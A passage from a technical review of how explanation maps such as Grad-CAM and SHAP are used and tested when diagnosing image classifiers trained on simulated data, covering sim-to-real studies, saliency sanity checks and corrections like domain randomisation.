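*Domain randomization for neural network classification* (Valtchev and Wu, 2021) compares a classifier trained on 20,000 photographs of cats and dogs with one trained on 20,000 simulated images. A game engine produced the simulated images by placing animal models in random poses among random objects, textures and lights. On 5,000 other photographs, the classifier trained on photographs scored about 97.5 percent and the one trained on simulated images scored about 86 percent.

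They then computed Grad-CAM and occlusion maps for a few simulated and real images, taking the first ones in each category rather than choosing them by hand. The Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted ears, eyes and other parts of the face, as one would hope. Each classifier was more likely to pick out the wrong feature in the kind of image it had not trained on. The occlusion maps were more spread out, with slightly more emphasis on a single eye.

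In the main comparison, Valtchev and Wu used the same feature extractor for both classifiers, a VGG-16 pretrained on other images. They kept it fixed and trained only the layers on top. For any picture, the feature maps $A^k$ in the Grad-CAM formula were therefore identical for both classifiers, and only the weights $\alpha_k$ could differ. This makes similar Grad-CAM maps more likely, so the sensible-looking maps are weak evidence that the second classifier learned the right features from simulation.

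The game engine had 10 cat models and 28 dog models. Using only one of each lowered accuracy on photographs by nearly 16 points, while changing the surrounding textures or the sky had little effect. Accuracy rose by almost 3 points when the animals stood in their default pose or when nothing blocked the view. The 11-point gap may therefore have come mainly from having too few kinds of cat and dog, since a network can focus on the face in every picture and still misclassify a breed missing from its training images.

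### Vision encoders for a robot arm

A vision encoder turns an image into a list of numbers that another program uses to choose a robot's movements. In *Bridging the Sim2Real Gap*, Yardi, Biruduganti and Ankile (2025) compared 23 existing encoders on more than 50,000 simulated and real frames of a robot arm building a small table. They had not trained these encoders on the simulation, so the study shows how encoders respond to simulated images, but not which cues encoders would learn if trained on them.

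Yardi and colleagues used two scores. For the Domain Invariance Score, they reduced every encoder's output to the same number $d$ of features, scaled each feature to run from 0 to 1, and compared the averages for real and simulated frames, $\mu_{\text{real}}$ and $\mu_{\text{sim}}$:

$$\text{DIS} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{sim}}\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

To calculate the Action Score, they trained a linear model to predict the robot's movement from the encoder's output, and subtracted the model's mean squared error on new frames from 1. Both scores are necessary because an encoder could make simulated and real frames look alike by discarding information that the robot needs.

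Encoders trained on pictures of hands or robots handling objects had higher Action Scores, and larger encoders were not consistently better. Yardi and colleagues rank a convolutional encoder called MCR first and a transformer called DinoV2-B last. The ranking by domain invariance is hard to interpret because a higher score means a closer match according to the formula, but the paper's plot places the best encoders at the low end of that axis. The plot may show the distance between the averages instead of the score.

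The scores cover the whole collection of frames, while the Grad-CAM maps compare only MCR and DinoV2-B on sample frames. MCR's maps highlighted the gripper and the objects in both simulated and real frames, while DinoV2-B's had no clear focus. Some of this difference may come from Grad-CAM itself, which was designed for convolutional networks. Yardi and colleagues treat the maps only as a supporting check and acknowledge that such maps are noisy. They did not run any of the encoders on a physical robot, so neither the scores nor the maps have yet been tested against real successes and failures.

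### Traffic signs on deliberately varied backgrounds

Training on simulated images can also produce more focused maps than training on real ones. In real photographs, an object and its surroundings are often linked. For example, stop signs are more common in cities than on motorways, so a network can use the street as a cue. A program that chooses the sign and the background independently removes this link. In the earlier linear example, the first training step for a background feature $x_j$ is then proportional to $\mathbb{E}[y]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j]$, which is zero when the two classes are equally common.

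However, a finite training set can still contain chance links between signs and backgrounds. If a program uses each of 1,000 backgrounds once, every background appears with only one sign, and a network can memorise the pairs. Showing each of 43 signs on every background would require 43,000 images, even with a single view of each sign.

*Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (Jin and Rinard, 2020) presents a method that needs fewer resources. A program draws a sign on a background, trains the network on the result, and then usually reuses that whole image as the background for the next sign, which is chosen at random. Parts of the old sign can remain visible, but the correct label is now the new sign's. If the network has learned to associate the old image with the old label, it makes a mistake and training corrects it. The program also uses the kind of adversarial training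 that Inkawhich and colleagues applied to radar images.

The only pictures of signs in the training set were 43 drawings, one for each type of German traffic sign. The networks were tested on 12,630 photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| Drawings on random backgrounds | 72.0% |
| Random backgrounds and adversarial training | 86.4% |
| Earlier images reused as backgrounds | 87.3% |
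| Reused images and adversarial training | 95.9% |

For comparison, Jin and Rinard cite an earlier network that scored 79.2 percent after training on 100,000 simulated signs in realistic street scenes. Varied backgrounds thus worked better than realistic ones. Breaking chance links between backgrounds and labels probably explains only part of the gain from reusing images, because the same change raised accuracy by 11 points on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters whose plain backgrounds offer no cue. The reused images may also help because they are harder.

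Jin and Rinard compared their best simulation-trained network with one of the same design trained on photographs. They computed Guided Grad-CAM maps, a more detailed version of Grad-CAM, for sample photographs. The simulation-trained network's maps concentrated on meaningful parts of the signs, while the photograph-trained network's maps were diffuse. Yet the photograph-trained network was more accurate on the test photographs, at 98 percent. Any background cues it relied on would still have worked there, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection.

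To measure this dependence, the researchers left the signs untouched in simulated images and searched for background pixels that would cause an error. With enough freedom to change the background, the search lowered the photograph-trained network's accuracy to zero, while their own network kept a passable accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the maps, but the test favoured their network, which had trained on the same drawings and on similar adversarial changes. Adversarial training also discourages a network from reacting to small changes anywhere in the image, which could by itself make the maps more focused. A fairer comparison would train the photograph network adversarially too.

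### Face swaps

Jain, Memon and Togelius (2022), in *A Dataless FaceSwap Detection Approach Using Synthetic Images*, report a similar contrast for networks that detect swapped faces. They trained one network on photographs and another on faces from the image generator StyleGAN3. Each training set had one class of original faces and one class of images in which a program had replaced the face with someone else's. All the images for the second network came from StyleGAN3, so the network could not use the generator's traces to tell the classes apart.

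In sample images, the network trained on generated faces had more focused gradient maps, but its accuracy was not consistently better. The table gives results for CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs that neither network had trained on. In each row, the same program made the swaps for training and testing.

| Swapping program | Trained on generated faces | Trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
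| SimSwap | 88.2% | 74.4% |
| SberSwap | 82.4% | 93.4% |

Training on generated faces raised accuracy by 14 points with one swapping program and lowered it by 11 with the other, so a more focused map in a few pictures is a poor guide to accuracy on new photographs. Further training on 12,000 photographs raised the accuracy of the networks trained on generated faces to 91.7 percent for SimSwap and 98.8 percent for SberSwap.

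## When explanation maps mislead

A few sample maps, like those of the face-swap networks, can't show whether the maps were wrong or just unrelated to accuracy. Other researchers have tested maps more strictly, on networks whose weights, training images or decision rules they controlled.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

If an explanation map shows what a network learned in training, replacing the trained weights with random ones should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some maps barely changed, so those maps could not have been showing anything the network had learned. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) write in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* that only a few methods passed, including the plain gradient and Grad-CAM.

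A method that fails this test may simply trace edges. This is a particular risk with simulated images because vehicles in them often have hard outlines against smooth ground. An edge-tracing map would highlight such an outline whether or not the network used it, and an engineer looking for rendering flaws could easily mistake the highlighted outline for one. The engineer can detect this problem with little effort by repeating the map with random weights.

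Passing the test is not enough, however. Grad-CAM passes, yet it highlighted the part of the image that the network built by Taimeskhanov and colleagues could not use. They measured the error on pictures with two objects of the same class, one of them in the blind area:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert M_{\text{blind}}\rVert}{\lVert M\rVert}.$$

Here $M$ is the map, $M_{\text{blind}}$ is its part in the blind area, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared values. The correct score is 0, and a perfectly even map would score $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 0.49. On one set of pictures, Grad-CAM averaged 0.23 and EigenCAM, a related method, averaged 0.52. The network was still a reasonable classifier, with 66.5 percent accuracy on ImageNet against 71.5 percent for the same design without the blind area. Editing the blind area would have exposed the maps' error, because the network's output would not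 have changed.

Numerical scores for maps can fail too. Average Drop, a common one, multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image intact and gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues tried a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels, and on 1,000 photographs it scored about as well as maps from real methods. The same map correctly received a low score on ROAD, which compares deleting the most important pixels first with deleting the least important first.

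### Networks with known decision rules

Nobody normally knows how a network reaches its answers, so it is hard to say whether a map is right. Kim and colleagues got around this with SMERF, a test in which they choose the rule. Each image is black and can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, in random positions. The labels follow one of seven rules, for example:

- The answer is 1 if the large box is present, and 0 otherwise.
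- The answer is 1 if both boxes are present, and 0 otherwise.
- If the large box is present, the answer depends on whether the small box is there too. If it is absent, the answer depends on the letter.

Kim and colleagues trained a network on each rule and checked that it gave the right answer for every combination of objects. They then counted a map as successful if more than half of it lay on the objects that mattered.

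For rules that involve a single object, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did not. Adding an irrelevant object drew attribution away from the relevant one, although the rule stayed the same. For rules that combine objects, only one method succeeded on every kind of image that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects, and only for one of the five rules. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under all seven rules, so its maps could not show which rule a network followed.

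The black background probably makes some of these methods look better than they are. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns no attribution to a black background, but the plain gradient can assign some. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method's worst results fell far below one half, even for the simple rules.

Some of the failures occur because a missing feature has no pixels for a map to highlight. Under the last rule in the list, an image with the large box but no small one gets the answer 0 because the small box is missing. A map can highlight the large box but not the absence of the small one. Missing speckle in a simulated radar image causes the same problem.

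SMERF also suggests a better way to recover such rules. Kim and colleagues verified each network's rule by comparing its answers on images that differed in one object. An engineer can do the same by changing the target, shadow or background one at a time.

### Cues that nobody suspects

In the radar example, the engineer already suspects the ground, but engineers often have no specific cue in mind. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) planted false cues in training images and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods did poorly, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Grouping maps automatically can help, as it did with the aeroplane padding, but only if the cue affects the maps consistently.

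In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) replaced the participants in a user study with a program. Their method, SimEvals, trains a second model, the agent, on the information that participants would receive. If the agent cannot learn to answer the study's question from the explanations, the explanations probably don't contain the answer.

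In the image test, the agent had to detect label errors in the training data of a dog-breed classifier. It was right more than 95 percent of the time when given the picture and the classifier's answer, but only 50 to 65 percent of the time when given the picture and a gradient-based map. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from maps here, but wrong labels are a different fault from false cues. They also wanted to test false cues but could not recreate the images from the earlier user study, in which false cues were the only fault for which participants did not rely mainly on the classifier's answers. The result is therefore weak evidence against using maps to look for simulator-only cues.

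Chen and colleagues' tests on tables of numbers are more encouraging. In one dataset of people's ages, jobs and incomes, they replaced the age of some high earners with the average, 38, so that being exactly 38 became a false sign of a high income. The agent, and later 20 people per type of explanation, had to say whether a model's data contained this fault.

| Information provided | Agent, 1 record | Agent, 10 records | Agent, 100 records | Agent, 1,000 records | People, 1,000 records |
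|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | 63% | 84% | 99.8% | 100% | 67% |
| Additive model | 65% | 88% | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 55% | 57% | 65% | 76% | 48% |
| Model's predictions only | 58% | 57% | 58% | 67% | 41% |

The additive model sums a separate function of each column, so its explanation comes from the model itself. Even the best explanations were little better than guessing with one record, but two of them revealed the fault almost every time with 100 records. People did much worse than the agent with the same material, so a viewer may miss information that an explanation contains.

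Pooling explanations across records works well for tables because each column means the same thing in every record. A pixel's meaning usually changes from image to image, but regions such as target, shadow and ground keep theirs, which is a good reason to compare regional averages over hundreds of radar images instead of inspecting a few heatmaps.

### The right region and the wrong answer

*Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a network that fails because it relies on the wrong part of an image improves when directed to the right part. The first test was a toy task, deciding whether a picture contained one cross or two. In the training pictures, the position of a small box in a bottom corner also revealed the answer, and in the test pictures that position was reversed. An ordinary network relied on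 the box and got almost every test picture wrong. Several methods that discouraged the network from using pixels outside the crosses improved both its maps and its answers.

They then moved to chest X-rays. In one task, networks had to detect enlarged hearts. Ninety percent of the training images with the disease came from one hospital collection and ten percent from another, and the test images reversed these shares. In the other task, pneumonia had the same kind of link with the direction from which the X-ray was taken. A mask marked the part of each image that should matter, and the team tried several ways of making the network ignore the rest:

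- *Shuffling* scrambles the pixels outside the mask during training.
- *ActDiff* penalises differences between the network's internal features for the shuffled and the original image.
- *GradMask* penalises large gradients outside the mask.

The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Overlap measures how closely the most important pixels in the gradient map match the mask, on a scale from 0 to 1. All values are averages over ten training runs.

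| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffling | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

For enlarged hearts, shuffling gave the best AUC but didn't improve the maps. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while overlap fell slightly. GradMask produced the best pneumonia maps, but its AUC was no better than guessing, though still well above 0.20.

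A likely reason is that the false cue extended inside the mask. Images from two hospitals can differ in contrast everywhere, including over the heart. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods cannot remove a cue inside the mask. They also warn that their training sets were small and the reversals extreme. The pneumonia maps are a particularly weak test, because even a network trained without the misleading link reached an overlap of only 0.17.

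The location of a map's highlights tracked accuracy in the toy task, where the cue was a separate object in a corner, but not in the X-rays, where the cue could be anywhere. Faults in a simulator's noise or contrast are more like the X-ray cue, which suggests that highlight location is less informative for diagnosing them.

### Regions that matter but do not predict the label

A map can also correctly show what the network uses and still lead to a wrong conclusion about the data. This happens with suppressor variables, which carry no information about the label themselves but help the network cancel noise in another feature.

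Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) give a two-variable example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. In radar terms, let $s$ be the property of a vehicle that reveals its class, and $d$ a random brightness offset that affects the whole image, both in decibels. The network receives the brightness of the vehicle and of the ground:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

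The best estimate of $s$ is $x_1 - x_2$. Its gradient is $(1, -1)$, so the ground seems to matter as much as the vehicle, although ground brightness alone gives no information about the class. Other methods also make the ground seem important. If $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, so that $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes 3 to the vehicle and −2 to the ground. Setting the ground to zero changes the output from 1 to 3.

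For linear models, a known correction replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output. If $s$ and $d$ are independent, this gives

$$\text{Cov}(x_1, x_1 - x_2) = \text{Var}(s), \qquad \text{Cov}(x_2, x_1 - x_2) = 0,$$

and the ground disappears from the explanation. Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to other models with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear surrogate $\tilde y = w^\top x$ around one image, for example with LIME. It then takes the training images near that image and computes

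$$a_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)}{\text{Var}(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

for each feature, where $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the result.

Their non-linear example has $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The ideal score is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. Its derivative with respect to $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, so ordinary maps nearly always give $x_3$ some importance. The surrogate's weights are proportional to $(s_2,\ s_1,\ s_1 - s_2)$, so the covariance of $x_3$ with $\tilde y$ is proportional to $s_2 - s_1 + (s_1 - s_2) = 0$.

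This calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood the features vary almost independently and the correction largely disappears, so the method needs a fairly wide neighbourhood containing many training images. It also needs regions that represent the same thing in every image. Gjølbye and colleagues report that it produces fewer false attributions than other methods on artificial images where the correct attributions are known.

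A suppressor does not predict the label even in simulated images, so it is not a simulator-only cue, but it can still cause errors on measured images. Suppose measured ground is 3 decibels brighter than the simulator's for the same offset, so that $x_2 = d + 3$. The network then computes $s - 3$ for every vehicle. PatternLocal would remove the ground from the map, hiding the source of the error. For this kind of diagnosis, an engineer should compute both the ordinary and the corrected map. A region that appears only in the ordinary map may be a suppressor, and the engineer should then check whether its relation to the rest of the image is the same in measured images.

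### Problems specific to networks trained on simulations

Simulators often get noise, contrast and fine texture wrong on the object as well as around it. Suppose one vehicle classifier relies on the length of the hull, and another relies on its smoothness because the renderer gave one class an unnaturally clean surface. A coarse explanation map would highlight the hull for both, so it wouldn't reveal that the second relies on a rendering error. Adding noise to the hull while preserving its length would distinguish the two, since only the second classifier's output should change much.

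Training on simulated images can leave some weights near their random starting values, and these weights can respond to clutter in measured images. A bright patch of clutter on the map may then reflect those weights rather than a cue the network learned. The map is still accurate about what that network does, and the patch may well explain the error, but fixing it requires a different remedy than fixing a false cue would. Training the network several times from different random starts helps to tell the two apart, because a learned cue should tend to recur, while the effect of leftover random weights should change from run to run.

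The viewer's expectations can also cause errors. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a tumour classifier that relies on a small cross at the bottom of X-ray scans. A map that correctly highlights the cross looks wrong to someone who expects it to highlight the tumour. Engineers who know their simulator have the opposite bias, towards accepting a map that fits their expectations. If they believe the simulated ground is too smooth, they will take a little brightness there as confirmation and may overlook an equally bright patch on the turret. It helps to write down in advance which region should stand out and by how much, and then compute each region's share of the heatmap. The heatmaps can also be inspected by someone who doesn't know which come from the suspect network and which from one with random weights.

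### Heatmaps for a detector of generated images

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) ran into several of these problems in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*. They wanted to detect generated photographs in online product reviews and justify each decision with a heatmap. Such a detector resembles a domain classifier.

The team had about 170,000 real photographs and 17,000 generated ones, and no product appeared in both the training and the test set. Their best model scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a measure of precision and recall. But the real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the team converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The scores of five detectors from other developers changed by at most 0.07 on the same test, so the conversion had not simply destroyed the evidence that the images were generated.

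The team first tried to fix this by converting the generated training images to WebP as well. The retrained model scored 0.998 on test images prepared the same way, but failed on generated files in their original format. It gave the typical file a 0.0004 probability of being generated and detected only a quarter of them. The review site had encoded the real photographs and the team had encoded the generated images, so the model had learned to recognise the team's encoder.

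Putting both classes through the same final conversion worked much better. It raised the score on files in their original formats by about 0.18 in a comparison with three training runs per setting. Kuturin and colleagues then re-encoded 3,000 files in eight ways and recorded how much the detector's probability changed. For the typical image, it changed by nearly 1 with the first repaired model and by 0.0001 with the final one. A third of the images still crossed the final model's decision threshold under at least one encoding. This test revealed a cue that a heatmap could not have identified, because the cue has no location in the image.

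The team also compared seventeen kinds of map on the two detectors. They blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and checked whether this changed the detector's score more than blurring regions from a random map. For the first repaired model, no map beat the random one on photographs in which a program had edited one area. That model called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, so its score was nearly constant and there was little for a map to explain. For the final detector, twelve of the seventeen maps beat the random one on edited photographs and eight on fully generated images. None of the Grad-CAM variants showed an advantage on either kind of image.

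Someone who had tested only the first repaired model could have wrongly concluded that the maps were useless. A simulation-trained network that gives nearly every measured image the same label would also make the maps look useless, and the merger classifier nearly did this on noisy galaxies. Before judging any explanation method, an engineer should therefore remove differences in file format and processing and check that the network's output varies.

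Overlap with the edited areas was again a poor guide to a map's quality. A plain blob in the centre of the picture, computed without the detector, overlapped those areas about as well as the team's best map. Occlusion overlapped them much less but did far better in the blurring test. The blurring test is also limited, because the team used no fill other than blur on the final detector. On the earlier detector, replacing blur with an average colour reversed whether the team's region-based maps had an advantage or a disadvantage. Kuturin and colleagues therefore treat a map that beats the controls as having passed one test, and do not claim that it is a faithful explanation.

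### Minimum checks before a map counts as evidence

The checks below are for a network trained on simulations, and they address the failures of explanation maps that researchers have demonstrated. The first five show that the network uses something in the highlighted region, and the last shows what that is.

1. Give simulated and measured images the same file format, scaling and final processing. Confirm that the network's raw score varies across the images under study.
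2. Recompute the maps with random weights, and reject the method if they hardly change.
3. Remove the highlighted region and compare the effect with removing equal areas chosen at random, from the centre and along edges. Use at least two fills and enough separate scenes to estimate the uncertainty.
4. Plant a known cue of the suspected kind and see whether the method finds it. The corner patch used to test Decisive-Feature Fidelity says little about whether a method can find missing noise on a vehicle.
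5. Repeat the analysis over several training runs and pool the results by region over many images.
6. Change the suspected property while leaving the rest of the region alone, and measure how the output responds. Check separately whether that property predicts the label in simulated and in measured images, since a suppressor affects the output without doing so.

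## Correcting the simulator or the training after a diagnosis

If the diagnosed cue caused a network's errors, a new network trained without that cue should make fewer errors on real images. Removing a harmless cue should not help, so correcting the simulator or the training is the strongest test of a diagnosis.

However, accuracy can improve after a correction even if the diagnosis was wrong, because retraining changes every weight and more varied training images often help for reasons unrelated to the cue. The test is more convincing if the engineer predicts which errors will disappear, compares the correction with an equally large change that leaves the cue in place, and trains each version several times. The measured images used for scoring should also not have been used in the diagnosis. None of the studies below meets all of these conditions.

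### Three kinds of correction

An engineer can respond to a simulator-only cue in three ways:

- *Make the simulation more faithful*, so that the cue looks as it does in measured images.
- *Vary the cue at random*, so that it no longer predicts the label. This is domain randomisation.
- *Penalise reliance on the cue* by adding a term to the training loss.

In the earlier two-feature example, the classifier was right only half the time on measured images, where the artefact $x_2$ was always −3. A faithful simulator would also set $x_2$ to −3 in every image, so the classifier could not use it to predict the label. Randomizing $x_2$ during training, or heavily penalizing its weight, would also make the classifier rely on $x_1$. Any of these three changes would raise accuracy on measured images to 84 percent.

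The results differ if the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose $x_2$ is a real property of the vehicles, and measured images show it just as the simulator does. A more faithful simulator keeps $x_2$, and accuracy stays at 99.9 percent, but randomising or penalising $x_2$ lowers accuracy to 84 percent. It is therefore important to check that measured images lack the cue before removing it.

Domain randomisation needs less knowledge of the measured images than a faithful simulation does. Tobin and colleagues introduced the visual form in 2017, varying textures, distracting objects, camera settings, lighting and image noise. Let $v$ stand for the features of the vehicle and $z$ for the cue. The original simulator draws images from $P(v, z, y)$, and randomisation replaces this with

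$$P(v, y)\,q(z),$$

where the engineer chooses the distribution $q$. The cue then says nothing about the label. The range of $q$ should be wide enough to include the values in measured images, since a deep network may respond unpredictably to values outside it.

Adding noise to a cue is less effective than randomising it. If noise raises the standard deviation of the artefact $x_2$ from 1 to 3 but leaves its mean at $3y$, the best rule changes from $x_1 + 3x_2$ to $x_1 + x_2/3$. If the artefact is −3 on every measured image, accuracy on those images rises from 50 percent to only 74 percent.

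### Editing infrared vehicles

In *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) used explanation maps to decide which parts of a simulation to change. They trained the small "nano" version of YOLOv8 on 9,000 measured images to find and name eight kinds of vehicle in night-time infrared video, where hot surfaces look bright. They then tested it on viewing angles at least 50 degrees from those in training.

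To cover the missing angles, the team rendered 9,000 images in the game engine Unity. They used free 3D models and manually set how strongly each surface emitted and reflected infrared light. They trained the detector on measured and simulated images together, so the study does not show what happens when a network trains on simulation alone.

The team then worked through these steps:

1. They looked for a pair of vehicles that the detector often confused.
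2. They computed SHAP maps for correct and incorrect answers, using 1,000 random masks per image, and combined the maps of 50 images. They compared vehicles in groups of similar viewing angles.
3. They looked for features that distinguished the two vehicles and for features that the two shared.
4. They edited a 3D model to strengthen a distinguishing feature or weaken a shared one, rendered new images and retrained the detector.

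In one case, the detector mistook the SUV for a BTR70 armoured carrier 57 times. The maps highlighted the rear of the vehicle when the detector recognised the SUV correctly, but the hot bonnet when it was wrong. The bonnet resembled the BTR70's hot exhaust seen from the opposite side. The simulated SUV was also too shiny, with reflections the real one lacked. Mital and colleagues made its surface less smooth, which brought it closer to the measured images, and these mistakes fell to 24.

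In the other case, the detector mistook the ZSU23 anti-aircraft gun for a BTR70 66 times, apparently because of the gun's hot engine panel. This time the team made the simulation less realistic by darkening the panel in the simulated images. The table gives the mean average precision out of 100 for three sizes of YOLOv8.

| Training images | Nano | Small | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured only | 90.0 | – | – |
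| Measured and original simulated | 94.6 | 95.6 | 89.6 |
| With the more realistic SUV | 95.7 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| With the less realistic ZSU23 | 95.7 | 95.8 | 89.9 |
| With both edits | 96.1 | 96.4 | 90.7 |

Each edit raised the nano detector's score by 1.1 points, and both together raised it by 1.5. Two standard training methods that give more weight to difficult examples did not raise the score (94.5 and 94.4). All the edits also helped the larger detectors, although the team had derived them from the nano detector's maps. The darkened panel helped those detectors very little, and the extra-large one did better with the SUV edit alone than with both edits.

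The fall from 57 mistakes to 24 is good evidence for the SUV diagnosis, because the edit reduced the error the team had targeted. But the team made no control edit, such as an equal change to a part of the SUV that the maps had not highlighted. The paper also describes no separate set of measured images for choosing the edits, so the team may have chosen the edits using the same images it later used for scoring, which would inflate the gains.

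The ZSU23 result is harder to explain. Mital and colleagues motivate their edits with a simple linear classifier, in which a feature's weight for one class is its average strength in that class minus its average strength in the other. Suppose a hot spot has an average strength of 1.0 in BTR70 images and 0.9 in ZSU23 images, so its weight for "BTR70" is 0.1. If the darkened panels lower the ZSU23 average to 0.5, the weight rises to 0.5, and a real ZSU23 with a hot panel should look more like a BTR70. Yet the detector mistook ZSU23s for BTR70s less often after the edit. Perhaps the darkened images forced it to learn other features of the ZSU23. The mistakes also became less common on the side of the vehicle that the team had not edited, so the edit evidently had broader effects than expected from the diagnosis.

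### Protecting the highlighted regions

*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), applies explanation maps during training rather than between training runs. A small robot must follow a lane on a model road and, in some tests, avoid obstacles. Its network receives a camera image and five navigation values, and outputs a speed for each of two wheels. The network learns by trial and error in a simulator, which rewards progress along the lane.

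The method, called XFD, first trains a teacher network with ordinary domain randomisation and freezes it. It then trains a student network as follows:

1. It computes the teacher's explanation map $A_T$ for each simulated image with DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input and passes the differences back to the pixels. The map runs from 0 to 1.
2. It takes the Fourier transform of the image $I$. Each spatial frequency has an amplitude, which mostly affects texture, colour and lighting, and a phase, which mostly carries shapes and positions.
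3. It multiplies the amplitudes by $1 + \eta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a bounded perturbation and $\eta$ sets its strength. It keeps the phases and converts the result back into an image $I^F$.
4. It blends the two images according to the map:
$$\tilde I = I + (1 - A_T)\odot(I^F - I).$$
5. It trains the student on $\tilde I$.

A pixel with a map value of 0.9 receives a tenth of the change, while one with a value of 0.1 receives nine tenths. The changes begin only after the student has learned basic driving, and then grow gradually.

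The training loss also contains a penalty on attribution outside the teacher's important regions. If $A_S$ is the student's map, this penalty is

$$L_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_u (1-A_T(u))\,A_S(u)}{\sum_u (1-A_T(u))}\right].$$

Two further terms train the student to produce a whole map similar to the teacher's and to match the wheel commands the teacher gives for the unaltered image. The student still learns from the usual reward, so it can become better than the teacher.

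Yao and colleagues compared XFD with standard training and with the domain-randomised teacher, training all three networks on one simulated layout. The table gives the average distance driven over ten runs, with lane following before the slash and obstacle avoidance after it. The paper doesn't state the unit, which is presumably metres.

| Test | Standard training | Domain randomisation | XFD |
|---|---|---|---|
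| Training layout, simulated | 5.88 / 6.10 | 10.22 / 10.01 | 11.00 / 10.86 |
| New layout A, simulated | 10.95 / 11.07 | 10.54 / 10.42 | 11.39 / 11.36 |
| New layout A, physical | 1.37 / 1.42 | 4.06 / 2.77 | 10.26 / 9.95 |
| New layout B, simulated | 4.04 / 4.13 | 9.09 / 8.30 | 10.72 / 10.96 |
| New layout B, physical | 0.77 / 0.98 | 2.91 / 2.85 | 9.63 / 9.77 |

On the simulated version of layout A, the three networks drove almost equally far. On the physical version, the XFD network drove more than seven times as far as the standard one when following the lane. However, the XFD network strayed further from the lane's centre on simulated layout A, with an average distance of 0.080 compared with 0.033 for the standard network. Yao and colleagues note that networks can score well on this measure by stopping early, but the standard network did not stop early there.

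The physical results are impressive, but they don't show that the maps caused them. The team did not test the Fourier changes without the maps, or the penalties without the Fourier changes. They also appear to have tested only one trained network per method, so the ten runs do not show how much results vary when a method's network is retrained.

XFD also does not check whether the cues the teacher uses exist in measured images. If the teacher relies on a simulator-only cue, its map will highlight that cue, the blending step will preserve it, and the penalties will encourage the student to use it. In sample images, the student's maps stayed on the lane markings and obstacles in both simulated and real scenes. But the loss had trained those maps to match the teacher's, so they are not independent evidence of a successful correction. Yao and colleagues caution that a plausible map does not guarantee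 successful control.

### Randomising the brightness of radar images

Added noise and other training changes had already brought large gains on SAMPLE, the paired radar dataset. *Soft Segmented Randomization*, by Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024), targets the difference between simulated and measured ground more directly. The team found that the mean and standard deviation of ground brightness differed between SAMPLE's simulated and measured images, and randomised both statistics.

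Their program fits three bell curves to the histogram of pixel brightness in each simulated image. The two darker curves mostly describe ground and shadow, and the brightest mostly describes the vehicle. The program adds noise to the image, then randomly changes the means of the two darker curves by up to 60 percent and their standard deviations by up to 40 percent. It then remaps the pixel values so the histogram follows the new curves. It alters about half the training images this way.

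The regions are ranges of brightness rather than places in the image, so dim parts of the vehicle change along with the ground. Kim and colleagues left the brightest curve unchanged because large changes to it erased the vehicle's bright points and reduced accuracy.

They trained eight kinds of network ten times each, using only simulated images. The table gives the average accuracy of four of these kinds on measured images. "Contrast" means a random change of contrast across the whole image.

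| Change to training images | ResNet18 | VGG-16 | AConvNet | AM-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 39.8% | 55.7% | 79.1% |
| Noise | 61.8% | 66.5% | 85.8% | 79.9% |
| Noise and contrast | 90.3% | 83.6% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| Brightness curves | 90.2% | 72.8% | 79.6% | 90.1% |
| Noise and brightness curves | 94.7% | 87.6% | 91.2% | 94.4% |

For ResNet18, changing the brightness curves alone raised accuracy by 38 points, compared with 9 for noise alone. This supports the diagnosis that the brightness of the simulated ground caused many of the errors. Varying brightness at all mattered more than targeting the darker parts of the histogram. Across the eight networks, combining noise with brightness curves gave scores only 2 to 8 points higher than combining noise with a simple change of contrast.

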